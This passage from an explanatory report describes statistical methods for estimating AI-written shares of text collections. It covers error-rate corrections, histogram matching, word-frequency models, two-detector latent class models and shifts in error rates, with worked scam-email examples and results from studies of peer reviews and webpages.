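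This is a danger because the middle row of the matrix reflects the analyst's mix of light and heavy edits in the test set. If scammers edit more lightly than that, the method will count many of their edited emails as human-written.

### Matching the histogram of scores

A histogram of scores can reveal problems that a flag rate does not show. The analyst divides the scores into bins and records the percentage of human test texts, and separately of AI test texts, that fall in each bin. The estimate is the share p for which the mix of the two histograms, (1 − p) × human + p × AI, is closest to the sample's histogram.

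| Score | Human test texts | AI test texts | Mix with 2% AI | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 5% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| Middle | 15% | 15% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 19.5% |
| High (flagged) | 5% | 80% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

Both samples have a flag rate of 6.5%, so the simple correction gives 2% for both. Sample A matches a 2% mix in every bin. Sample B doesn't match any mix, because 15% of each kind of text should get middle scores, but 19.5% of the sample did. With 10,000 emails, chance can't explain the difference. Sample B must contain some kind of email that the test texts don't represent, perhaps lightly edited AI text, and the analyst should find out what it is before publishing an estimate. A good match is only weak evidence that the test texts represent the emails, since a change in the emails could also produce a histogram that looks like an ordinary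 mix.

There are several ways to define "closest". One common choice, the Hellinger distance, is the square root of

1 − Σ √(observed fraction × mixed fraction)

where the sum runs over the bins. Moreo and colleagues show that another measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, makes histogram matching equivalent to maximum likelihood. It then does the same job as EM but doesn't need calibrated scores, because the test texts show directly how each kind of text scores.

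Narrow bins keep more information but need more test texts. With 250 AI texts and 50 bins, the average bin would hold five texts, so much of the histogram's shape would be noise. Moreo and colleagues avoid bins by replacing each test text's score with a small smooth bump and adding up the bumps. Their two versions of this method had average ranks of 1.9 and 2.2, slightly better than EM.

### Fitting the share from word frequencies

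An analyst can also skip the detector and estimate the share from word frequencies. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much of the text in peer reviews at artificial intelligence conferences came from language models, without classifying individual reviews or sentences.

For example, suppose the word "commendable" appears in 1 in 1,000 human sentences and 10 in 1,000 AI sentences. If it appears in 19 of 10,000 new sentences, or 1.9 in 1,000, the estimated share of AI sentences is (1.9 − 1) / (10 − 1), or 10%. This is the Rogan-Gladen formula, with the word as a detector that has a sensitivity of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A detector this weak gives a margin of error of over nine percentage points, so the method combines many words.

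Liang and colleagues used adjectives, after removing technical terms. They took human reviews from before ChatGPT and gave a language model the same papers and reviewing instructions to produce AI reviews. For each adjective t, they measured the fraction of human sentences that contain it, p(t), and the fraction of AI sentences that do, q(t). They treated the words as independent, so the probability of the adjectives in a human sentence x is

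P(x) = product of p(t) for adjectives in x × product of 1 − p(t) for all the others

The formula for an AI sentence, Q(x), is the same with q(t) in place of p(t). If a fraction α of the sentences are AI-written, the log-likelihood of the whole collection is

L(α) = Σ log[ (1 − α)·P(x) + α·Q(x) ]

and the estimate is the α that makes this largest.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and AI reviews with known AI shares. The human reviews were written for ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference, before ChatGPT's release. The table gives estimates from the main version, a version tested on AI reviews generated with a different prompt, and a version that used adverbs instead of adjectives.

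| True AI share | Main version | Different prompt | Adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 6.2% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| 15% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 12.1% |
| 25% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 19.9% |

The main version was never off by more than 1.8 points, compared with 6.2 for the best of three classifiers on the same kind of test. Its estimates were too high at low shares and too low at high ones. The published margin for the 0% mixture is only 0.1 points either way, so the interval excludes the true share. An analyst can correct an estimate by using the validation table to find the true share that produces it.

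The estimate was 10.6% for ICLR's 2024 reviews (about 10% in the table), which were written after ChatGPT's release, and 16.9% for reviews at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Reviews for the Nature family of journals showed no significant change.

These estimates are shares of sentences, not of reviews. If a tenth of all sentences are AI-written, one reviewer in ten may have used a model for everything, or every reviewer may have used one for a tenth of the text. The method also measures only substantial changes. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct typos and grammar in human-written reviews, the estimate barely rose, but the method did detect reviews that ChatGPT had expanded from an outline.

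The approach scales easily because it only counts words. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied it to 1.12 million papers. They estimated that language models had substantially modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts by September 2024. The estimate for November 2022, just before ChatGPT, was 2.4%, which gives an idea of the false positives. Other applications include consumer complaints, company and government press releases, and job postings, where the estimates rose quickly after ChatGPT's release and then levelled off.

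### Changing words and scam templates

A levelling-off can mean that people stopped adopting language models, or that the models stopped using the telltale words. In the "commendable" example, suppose a newer model uses the word in only 4 of 1,000 sentences. If the true share were 10%, the word would appear in 1.3 of every 1,000 sentences, and an analyst still using the old model's rate would estimate a share of 3%.

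The words that signal AI writing change over time. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" became less common in scientific abstracts after March and April 2024, around the time researchers identified them as signs of AI. According to *Beyond Via* (2026), newer models no longer use either word, while most of the models it tested strongly favour "furthermore". *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) found that style words were much more likely to rise and then fall in the language-model era than before it. The paper suggests that writers may be adapting to avoid detection, which scammers would have even more reason to do.

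The prompts and models used to produce the AI reference text can affect the estimate as much as the passage of time. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, cite two studies that used this kind of method on computer science abstracts from early 2024 and estimated AI's share at 35% and 18%.

Holzwarth and colleagues avoid AI reference text altogether. They count the fraction of papers that contain at least one of a set of marker words, and project what it would have been without language models from the trend in 2018–2022. If the observed fraction is q and the projected one is h, then AI's share is at least

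(q − h) / (1 − h)

because at most all of the AI-assisted papers contain a marker word. For "these", the observed fraction in December 2025 abstracts was 50% and the projected one 33%, which gives a share of at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%. A larger set of words raises this lower limit, because more AI-assisted papers contain at least one of them. The researchers choose the set that gives the highest limit without too much sampling error and treat the result as the estimate. In simulations it was within two points of the truth.

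Their estimate for full biomedical papers in December 2025 is 89%. It counts papers with AI help anywhere in the text, so it isn't comparable with the 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts. It also depends on human vocabulary having followed its old trend for three years, but people may have picked up words from language models or started avoiding them in that time.

The method would work badly on short scams, because many wouldn't contain a marker word. Suppose AI's true share is 40%, but only 30% of AI-assisted emails and 5% of human-written ones are long enough to contain one. Then 15% of all emails contain a marker word, and the lower limit on AI's share is (0.15 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or about 11%.

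Scam templates can also distort word counts. Liang and colleagues found the adjective "exceptional" more often in AI reviews. If a person writes a letter about an exceptional investment and a gang sends 4,000 copies, the word's frequency jumps even though no AI was involved. The earlier precautions for large campaigns are just as necessary here.

### False positives in old review papers

Even if models don't change, methods based on word frequencies can misclassify one genre as AI-generated. In October 2025, arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, restricted review and position papers in computer science, citing the amount of AI-generated material. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, a January 2026 study of that decision, applied both the Pangram detector and Liang and colleagues' method to titles and abstracts.

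The study first tested both methods on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. The word-frequency method estimated that 13.1% of the review papers and 1.9% of the others were AI-generated, while Pangram flagged none. Review papers may simply use more of the words the method associates with AI. For example, "comprehensive" is on the peer-review study's list of AI-typical adjectives, and researchers have long used it to describe their literature reviews.

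The authors, Elazar and Antoniak, treated these figures as false-positive rates and corrected each group separately with the Rogan-Gladen formula. The correction more than halved the gap between the groups:

| Computer science papers, 2023–2025 | Review papers | Other papers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies before correction (worked back from the corrected figures) | 31.7% | 15.6% | 16.1 points |
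| Word frequencies after correction | 21.4% | 14.0% | 7.4 points |
| Pangram | 20.0% | 11.4% | 8.6 points |

If Elazar and Antoniak had used the 1.9% rate for both groups, their estimate for review papers would have stayed at about 30%. A study comparing types of scams, such as investment offers and delivery notices, could have the same problem, so each type needs its own control sample.

The corrected figures may be somewhat low because the correction doesn't account for misses. In the ICLR validation, the estimate rose by 21.7 points when the true share rose by 25. Misses may also have become more common. Between 2023 and 2025, the corrected estimate for review papers rose from 12.9% to 28.2%, while Pangram's flag rate rose from 7.4% to 43.3%. This difference could be partly because newer models use different words, but the two methods also don't measure exactly the same thing. Both methods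 show that AI use rose and was more common in review papers, so that is the safest conclusion.

### Verifying a random subsample

An analyst can occasionally find out for certain whether a few of the emails in the sample are AI-assisted. A company whose email service includes an AI writing assistant could check its logs for a random sample of spam sent through that service, although it would miss text that spammers wrote with other tools. Investigators who seized a gang's computers might find its chatbot history.

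Prediction-powered inference combines a small verified sample with a detector's results on the rest. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes its use for estimating disease prevalence, with predictions for everyone in a study and confirmed diagnoses for a few. The formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) becomes, for emails,

estimate = AI share of verified emails + λ × (flag rate of unverified emails − flag rate of verified emails)

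where λ controls how much weight the detector gets. Suppose an analyst verifies 500 of 10,000 scam emails at random and finds that 12, or 2.4%, are AI-assisted. The detector flags 7.2% of these 500 and 6.5% of the others. The verified sample happens to contain slightly too many flagged emails, so it probably contains slightly too many AI-assisted ones as well. With λ = 0.23, the estimate is 2.4% + 0.23 × (6.5% − 7.2%), or 2.2%.

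For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is correct on average even if the detector is badly biased, because the bias affects both flag rates equally. The detector's published error rates therefore don't need to apply to scams. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, found that simply treating predictions as the truth gave intervals that missed the correct value in all of its applications.

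The choice of λ still affects precision. For the detector in the scam email example, at a true share of 2%, the standard errors are:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 500 verified emails alone | 0.63 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 1.04 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.23 | 0.57 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, with 1,250 test texts | 0.96 points |

Giving the detector full weight makes the estimate worse than ignoring it, because most of its flags are false positives. The best λ gives a modest improvement. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that predictions reduce the number of labels needed by about R², the squared correlation between predictions and labels, which is 18% here. At a true share of 20%, the same detector would have an R² of 56% and cut the verification work by more than half.

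Verifying 500 random emails, even without using the detector, gives a more precise estimate than the Rogan-Gladen correction does with 1,250 test texts. The sample has to be random because checking only flagged emails would show how many flags are correct, but not how many AI-assisted emails the detector missed. The verification also has to be reliable, and a person's opinion about whether an email sounds like a chatbot isn't good enough.

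### Which method to use

Analysts studying scam email should verify a random subsample if they can. Otherwise, the simple correction is a sensible main estimate, and histogram matching, which uses the same test texts, can serve as a check. EM is worth the extra work when the detector is weak but well calibrated. Word frequencies work better for large collections of long, varied text than for short messages built from templates.

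| Method | What it needs | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple correction | Both error rates at one threshold | Error rates that differ in the sample |
| Expectation-maximisation | Calibrated scores and AI's share of the calibration set | Poor calibration, or a change in how either kind of text looks |
| Matrix inversion | Test texts of every kind | Kinds that get similar labels, or a different mix of edits |
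| Histogram matching | Enough test texts to fill each bin | Thin bins, or a change in how either kind of text scores |
| Word frequencies | Old human text and realistic AI text of the same genre | New models or prompts, repeated templates |
| Marker words without AI text | Several years of old human text | Short messages, or a change in human vocabulary |
| Prediction-powered inference | Reliable labels for a random subsample | Selective or unreliable verification |

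## Combining several detectors and correcting group by group

Detectors make more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others. Correcting with a single pair of error rates can therefore give the right AI share for a whole collection of scams but badly wrong shares for the groups within it. Analysts can instead correct each group with its own error rates. They can also run a second detector, which can let them estimate the error rates even without labelled text, provided the two detectors make unrelated mistakes.

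### One pair of error rates for different groups

Suppose an analyst collects equal numbers of romance scams and fake delivery notices, and 10% of each are AI-assisted. The detector catches 80% of the AI-assisted messages of both kinds. It wrongly flags 2% of human-written romance scams but 12% of human-written delivery notices, because the notices imitate a formal style. Its false-positive rate across both groups is 7%.

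| | Romance scams | Delivery notices | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Flag rate | 9.8% | 18.8% | 14.3% |
| Corrected with the 7% rate | 3.8% | 16.2% | 10.0% |
| Corrected with each group's own rate | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The overall estimate is correct, but AI use appears to be four times as common in delivery notices as in romance scams. The same error can also hide a real difference. If 21.5% of the romance scams were AI-assisted and the delivery notices stayed at 10%, both groups would have a flag rate of 18.8%, and the analyst would find no difference.

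Even the overall figure is right only because the control sample and the new sample have the same mix of groups. If the control sample were half romance scams but the new sample were 80%, the flag rate would be 11.6% and the corrected share 6.3%, although the true share in both groups is still 10%.

Correcting by group helps only if the detector works on every group. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested public detectors on Kazakh, and one of them flagged 81.4% of human-written passages. When the researchers reset the thresholds to flag about 1% of human text, the English-trained detectors could not usefully separate AI text from human text, so no correction could recover the AI share from their results. A detector the researchers trained on Kazakh was good at ranking AI text above human text, but at its default threshold it flagged 7.6% of all human passages and 10.3% of those from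 the web. An analyst would therefore need separate error rates for different kinds of text, even within one language.

When groups are narrow, each has few control texts. A hierarchical model assumes that the groups' error rates vary around a common average, and it pulls the rates of small groups towards that average. Suppose the average false-positive rate is 5% and the pull is equivalent to adding 100 texts at that rate to each group. A group with 4 flags in 40 texts then gets a rate of 9/140, or 6.4%, instead of 10%. A group with 400 flags in 4,000 texts gets 9.9%. The model estimates the strength of the pull from how much the groups' rates differ.

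Epidemiologists used this approach during the coronavirus pandemic. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) modeled error rates hierarchically and reweighted its estimates to match a known population. *Estimating Seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 in Ohio* (Kline, Li and colleagues, 2020) also used several diagnostic tests.

### Combining two detectors' flags

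The simplest way to combine two detectors is to count a text only if both flag it. Suppose each has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and their mistakes are independent. The combined rule then counts 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of AI-assisted emails but only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of human-written ones. If 2% of the 10,000 scam emails are AI-assisted, requiring both flags reduces the standard error of the corrected share from 0.96 to about 0.3 percentage points, with the same number of test texts.

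Real detectors often make the same mistakes. In the 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by non-native speakers, which Schnell describes in more detail, the average false-positive rate was 61.3%, and all seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays. If their mistakes had been independent, all seven would have flagged about three essays at most.

An analyst who has labelled test texts doesn't need to assume that the detectors' errors are independent. The analyst can run both detectors on those texts, measure how often they agree on each kind of text, and then treat the pair as a single detector with the resulting error rates.

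### Two detectors and no labelled text

Epidemiologists often don't know the true disease status of any group of people. Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that two imperfect tests can still be enough to estimate both the tests' error rates and the prevalence of the disease.

Let p be AI's share of a group of emails, s₁ and s₂ the two detectors' sensitivities, and f₁ and f₂ their false-positive rates. If the detectors' mistakes are independent for each kind of email, the four possible results have these probabilities:

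- both flag: p·s₁·s₂ + (1 − p)·f₁·f₂
- only the first flags: p·s₁·(1 − s₂) + (1 − p)·f₁·(1 − f₂)
- only the second flags: p·(1 − s₁)·s₂ + (1 − p)·(1 − f₁)·f₂
- neither flags: p·(1 − s₁)·(1 − s₂) + (1 − p)·(1 − f₁)·(1 − f₂)

The four frequencies must add up to 100%, so one group of emails gives only three free frequencies, too few to find five unknowns. A second group with a different AI share adds three more free frequencies but only one more unknown, its own share, provided the error rates are the same in both groups.

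| Detectors | Groups | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

In general, R detectors need at least R/(2^(R−1) − 1) groups, as *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* explains.

Hui and Walter's example uses two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, which doctors had given to people in a US school district and at a sanatorium.

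| | Both positive | Mantoux only | Tine only | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district (555 people) | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Sanatorium (1,322 people) | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

Tuberculosis was rare in the school district, so most disagreements between the tests there came from false positives, while most at the sanatorium came from missed cases. This contrast lets the method separate the two kinds of error. It estimates a prevalence of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% at the sanatorium, with false-positive rates of 0.7% for the Mantoux and 1.6% for the Tine, and miss rates of 3.4% and 3.1%. The researchers who supplied the sanatorium data had found similar miss rates, 3.0% and 3.3%, among 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis.

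The equations also have a second solution that fits equally well, in which the sick and the healthy are swapped and each test is wrong about as often as it is right in the first solution. The analyst has to rule this out by requiring at least one detector to be better than chance.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's three assumptions: the groups have different prevalences, the tests have the same error rates in every group, and their errors are independent given the true status. The first two are hard to satisfy together for scams. Delivery notices and romance scams may have different AI shares, but they also have different false-positive rates. It is better to compare the same kind of scam in two different months, as long as scammers didn't change models in between.

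The method can also need a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a paper on planning a trial of a cattle tuberculosis test, reports simulations in which estimating a sensitivity of 70% to within about five points took 50,000 samples. An analyst who has old human-written scams can measure the false-positive rate more simply, by running the detector on them. Hui and Walter did something equivalent when they measured the Tine test's false-positive rate in the low-prevalence school district. They got 1.7%, compared with 1.6% from the full method.

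### When detectors miss the same texts

Hui and Walter consider independent errors reasonable if the tests have "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two text detectors are more alike than that because they read the same words. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, explain that medical tests make the same errors because severe cases are easier for every test to detect and because some tests share a mechanism. Similarly, an unedited chatbot email is easy for most detectors to catch and a heavily edited one is hard, and two detectors from one company may have learned from the same examples.

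Correlated misses can make the two-detector model underestimate AI's share. As an extreme case, suppose AI's share of scam emails is 20% one month and 40% the next. Half of the AI-assisted emails are unedited, and both detectors flag all of them. The other half are so heavily edited that neither detector flags any. There are no false positives. Both detectors therefore flag the same 10% of emails in the first month and the same 20% in the second. The model fits these results exactly with perfect detectors and AI shares of 10% and 20%, half the true figures. Correlated false positives cause the opposite error, because the model can count human emails as AI-assisted when both detectors flag them.

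Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, examined less extreme cases. They simulated 504,000 studies with four tests, two of which tended to miss the same sick people, and analysed them as if all four were independent. The analysis overestimated the sensitivities of the two related tests by a median of 9.4 percentage points and tended to underestimate prevalence. Only about 18% of the 95% intervals for those sensitivities contained the true value. This share fell to about 5% in the largest studies, with 5,000 people each, because more data narrowed the intervals without removing the bias.

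Standard checks of fit did not reliably show which tests were related. The most common check, which compares the observed and predicted correlations between tests, identified the related pair in 12.1% of the simulations and wrongly flagged the two unrelated tests in 64.9%. In a typical case, the model fit the related pair's high agreement by using the wrong error rates, which could not account for the agreement between the other two tests.

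*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found that the bias was generally small when a hidden factor had a moderate effect on both tests. In *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic-test performance*, Torrance-Rynard and Walter also found fairly small biases in many cases, but they were more concerned about settings with low prevalence and many false positives. A study of scams would be such a setting if few of them were AI-assisted.

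Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for correlation even when it is uncertain or expected to be small, because doing so reduces precision only slightly. But it adds unknowns. According to *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001), classical methods need at least four tests to estimate them. A Bayesian analysis can use fewer tests by adding priors, which describe how plausible each value is before the analyst sees the data. Labelled AI texts are a better source of information about the correlation, since the analyst can count how often both detectors miss the same text.

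### A model of 5.1 million webpages

Visokay and colleagues combined these methods to estimate AI's share of webpages. They drew their two-stage sample, described earlier, from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026, aiming for 20,000 domains from each. They divided the domains into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a domain by the number and importance of the sites that link to it, and used the tiers to decide how many domains of each kind to draw.

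They sorted the pages into cells by language, length, domain ending (such as .com or .gov) and PageRank tier. The sample contained 394 cells. Across 71 snapshots, that makes almost 28,000 combinations with an average of roughly 200 pages each, too few to estimate every combination separately. The model therefore calculates the log-odds of AI use in each cell by adding separate effects for the four characteristics and a smooth trend over time. This way, data from one cell also inform the estimates for other cells with the same language or tier.

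Within each cell, the probability of each combination of flags is the same as in Hui and Walter's equations. Pangram's open model scored every page, while Binoculars scored only pages with some English, because it had caught just 15% of non-English AI text in tests. The rest of the model covers the error rates:

- **False-positive rates** come mainly from the 30 control-period snapshots. They vary with the detector and all four page characteristics.
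- **Sensitivities** start from benchmarks. Each detector has one for pages with some English, and Pangram's open model has another for the rest. The model allows sensitivity to vary between benchmarks, so disagreement among them adds to the uncertainty.
- **Drift** allows the error rates to change once, after the control period, and then stay at their new values.

The drift has a bell-shaped prior centred on no change, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds for the false-positive rate and 0.25 for sensitivity. A shift of one standard deviation down or up would move a 4.5% false-positive rate to 2.8% or 7.2%, and a 72.5% sensitivity to 67% or 77%. Visokay and colleagues chose the narrower prior for sensitivity because, after the control period, only the prior distinguishes a change in sensitivity from a change in AI's share.

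The last step is poststratification, which reweights the cells to match the full population:

overall share = Σ (pages in cell × AI share in cell) / Σ (pages in cell)

The page counts refer to all eligible pages in a snapshot, not just the sampled ones. The same calculation with whole language groups reproduces the overall estimate for August 2026:

| Language | Share of eligible pages | Estimated AI share | Contribution |
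|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 35.9% | 32.8% | 11.8 points |
| No English | 37.3% | 17.0% | 6.3 points |
| English and another language | 25.0% | 20.2% | 5.1 points |
| Unknown | 1.7% | 27.8% | 0.5 points |
| All pages | 100% | 23.6% | |

Correcting by group was essential for the bilingual pages because the open model flagged 28.5% of them in the control period, more than their estimated AI share in 2026.

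The estimates also differ widely by type of site. AI's share was 29.5% on .com domains, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. It was 11.6% in the most heavily linked tier and 27.5% in the least linked. Some of these gaps could arise because the groups contain different kinds of pages, so Visokay and colleagues recalculated the estimates as if every domain ending had the same mix of languages, page lengths and tiers. The gap between .com and .gov fell only from 23.6 to 18.9 percentage points. But .gov pages covered just 22.5% of that common mix, so the adjusted figure relies heavily on the model's predictions for combinations not found on .gov.

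### Checking whether the detectors' errors were independent

Visokay and colleagues tested the independence assumption with labelled text. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the 1.77 million control-period pages with some English, compared with 5,422 expected if their false positives were independent. The correlation was −0.002, so the assumption held almost perfectly for human text.

The two detectors' results were not independent on AI text. On the RAID benchmark, they both flagged the same 1,670 of 2,891 AI texts, compared with 1,512 expected if they were independent, and the correlation was 0.27. The correlation was 0.18 on texts that people and models had written together, and 0.48 on a smaller English set. According to the paper, this probably makes its estimate of AI's share too low, but the size of the error has not been measured.

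The researchers left out a third detector, Pangram 4, because its errors were too similar to those of the open model, which the same company had made. The correlation between the two detectors' errors was 0.43 on RAID and 0.56 on the co-written texts. On RAID, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that the open model missed, but only 4% of those the open model caught. Treating the two as independent would have counted much of the same evidence twice and made the interval too narrow. Cost was another obstacle, because Pangram charges by the word. Leaving Pangram 4 out was reasonable, though it was the detector with the fewest false positives.

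### How much the web estimate depends on its assumptions

The estimate relies mostly on one detector. For the control period, the fitted difference between Binoculars' sensitivity and its false-positive rate ranged from −0.06 to 0.04 across cells, so it did about as well as chance. Its fitted sensitivity was 4.6%, compared with 34% to 73% on the benchmarks, and the drift raises this to only about 18% for later pages. In the most recent snapshots, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that the open model flagged.

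The 4.6% probably arises because the model counts some control-period false positives as AI text. It allows for a small AI share even before 2022, with a prior centred near 1% for the reference group of pages, so it attributes some of the open model's flags to real AI use. Pangram 4's results for the same period suggest that almost all those flags were mistakes. If so, the pages counted as AI were human-written, and Binoculars would flag them at about its false-positive rate of 3%. The overall estimate for December 2021 is about 1.9%, so this problem alone might make later estimates up to about two points too high.

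An error in sensitivity could matter more. The fitted gap for the open model reaches 0.97 in some cells with English text, so its fitted sensitivity must be at least 97% before the drift and about 93% after it. But its sensitivity was only 72.5% on the benchmarks that didn't overlap with its training data. If that were its real sensitivity on webpages, the simple correction would raise the English-only estimate from 32.8% to over 40%.

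The fitted drifts are also surprisingly large, given that the prior makes a sensitivity shift of more than 0.5 in log-odds unusual. The open model's sensitivity shifts by −0.90 for pages with English and +0.78 for the rest, both more than three prior standard deviations. Binoculars' sensitivity shifts by about six prior standard deviations. The benchmarks and the webpages therefore disagree strongly, and the estimate depends on how the statistical model reconciles them.

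Visokay and colleagues refitted the model in 16 other ways, and tried a 17th on a smaller sample:

| Assumptions | AI's share in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published model | 23.6% |
| 14 variants with a single drift and a time trend | 22.3% to 24.2% |
| No drift | 27.7% |
| No time trend in AI use | 5.2% |
| Error rates that drift gradually (smaller sample) | 9% to 22% |

There is good reason to reject two of these. The version without drift fits the data much worse. The version without a time trend fits worse still, and it can match the rise in flags only if the open model does worse than chance on pages with English. The 14 similar results are less reassuring than they look, because those variants all allow only one change in the error rates.

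Gradual drift is harder to rule out. Visokay and colleagues couldn't distinguish it from a single shift using the data, and the estimate ranged from 9% to 22% depending on how quickly they let the error rates change. The published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% therefore depends on the assumption that the false-positive rate changed only once. It is probably also too narrow because the model doesn't account for similarity between pages on the same site.

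The non-English estimate is the least certain of the main language estimates because only one detector scored those pages. Across the published model and the 14 variants, it ranged from 13.3% with more drift allowed in sensitivity to 18.4% with less. But English-only pages had a higher AI share in every version, so the direction of the difference is much better established than its size. The estimate that long pages are about twice as likely as short ones to involve AI is weaker, because the model assumes the same sensitivity at every length.

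The results are also hard to reconcile with those of Bestvater and colleagues, who used the same open model and flagged 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues say that their detector would flag roughly 13–19% of all English-language captures if they didn't first extract the main text. They say this range "brackets" Pew's figure, but Pew's 10% is below it. Differences in text extraction and page selection may explain part of the gap, but the rest is unexplained.

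### Adapting the model to scams

These figures describe webpages in general, including shops, government sites and personal blogs. They don't measure how much spam or fraud involves AI, and the study excludes almost all short posts and messages. An analyst could reuse the model's structure for scam email, but would have to replace most of its data.

Common Crawl publishes an index of every page it captures, so Visokay and colleagues could calculate selection probabilities and population weights. No such index exists for scams. An email provider could count the messages its filter caught each month by scam type, language and length, and use those counts as weights, but the result would describe only the messages the filter caught.

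For each of these groups, the analyst would also need control-period scams and AI-assisted test scams, as described earlier. Sensitivity probably varies by type of scam as well as by language, since an AI-written delivery notice may be harder to detect than an AI-written romance scam.

A scam study's model would need an effect for each campaign, because one campaign may send thousands of nearly identical messages. Visokay and colleagues left out comparable site effects because adding one for each of 505,974 domains would have taken too much computing power, and they had few pages from most domains.

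A second detector is worth including only if it works on scams. Before scoring the full collection, the analyst should run both detectors on the labelled test scams and measure how often they miss the same AI-assisted scams. If the second detector adds little, a single good detector with more test texts would give an estimate that is simpler and easier to check. If both work but share many misses, the model needs a correlation term for AI-assisted messages, which the web study lacked.

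## Finding and bounding shifts in the error rates

Every correction based on a detector's error rates assumes that the rates measured on test texts also hold for the sample. Those rates can change if scammers switch to a new language model or start rewriting its output. An analyst can't detect such a change from flag counts alone, but can often detect it with fresh test texts, and can account for any remaining uncertainty by reporting a range of shares instead of a single figure.

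### Three kinds of shift

Under label shift, AI's share of scam emails changes, but the features of AI-assisted emails and of other scam emails don't. This would happen if a gang began using the same model and prompts as scammers who already use AI. The detector would still flag the same fraction of AI-assisted emails because, as *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) explains, a classifier's results for each class stay the same if the items in that class do. The simple correction, EM, and histogram matching therefore still work, but the raw flag rate and the plain average of calibrated scores don't.

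Label shift is a natural starting assumption for AI text, because whether a person or an AI wrote a text partly determines its wording. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) associates label shift with cases where an item's class determines its features, and covariate shift with cases where the features determine the class, as when readers decide from a review's words whether it is favourable.

In covariate shift, the mix of texts changes, for example in length or topic, but the chance that a given text is AI-assisted stays the same. Suppose 30% of long scam emails and 10% of short ones are AI-assisted, and short emails rise from 50% to 80% of all scams. The AI-assisted share then falls from 20% to 14%. If a detector's scores are calibrated at both lengths, they still average 0.30 on long emails and 0.10 on short ones, so the overall average correctly falls to 0.14. The simple correction can fail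 because a detector's overall error rates depend on the mix of texts, as they did for romance scams and delivery notices. Correcting each length group with its own error rates would solve this.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between a text's features and its origin. For example, a new model might avoid the phrases that a detector learned to associate with AI, which would make emails with low scores much more likely to be AI-assisted than before. The detector's error rates and calibration would then both be out of date, and no formula could correct them without new labelled texts or other information about the change.

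### An experiment with product reviews

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, tested six estimators under each kind of shift. The estimators had to estimate the share of favourable reviews among Amazon reviews of books and electronics, which could be checked against the star ratings. Each estimator learned from 5,000 reviews and estimated the share in samples of 500. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of four of the estimators when half the training reviews were favourable.

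| Product mix | Favourable reviews in the samples | Raw count | Simple correction | Average calibrated score | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 75% | 6.8 | 1.9 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| Trained on electronics, tested on books | 50% | 10.7 | 14.7 | 6.5 | 20.0 |
| Books' share 50 points higher than in training | 75% | 9.3 | 3.8 | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| Trained on electronics, tested on books | 75% | 23.1 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 23.6 |

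In the first row, which shows label shift, the simple correction and EM had less than a third of the raw count's error. In the second row, only the products changed. Averaging the scores did best there, and EM did worst. EM and the simple correction did better again in the third row, where the share and the mix both changed. In the last row, every method was off by more than 20 points.

A scam study is most likely to resemble the third row, since scammers change their targets and adopt AI at the same time. In that case, the simple correction and EM are still reasonable unless the new emails are completely different from the test texts.

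González and colleagues also changed the make-up of just one class by adding or removing favourable book reviews. The corrections became less accurate and sometimes made the estimates worse. Something similar would happen if scammers started editing their AI-written emails more heavily, because the detector's sensitivity would fall while its false-positive rate stayed the same. The researchers point out that the problem would reduce to label shift if the hidden subgroups had their own labels. This is a good reason to estimate the shares of edited and fully generated emails separately.

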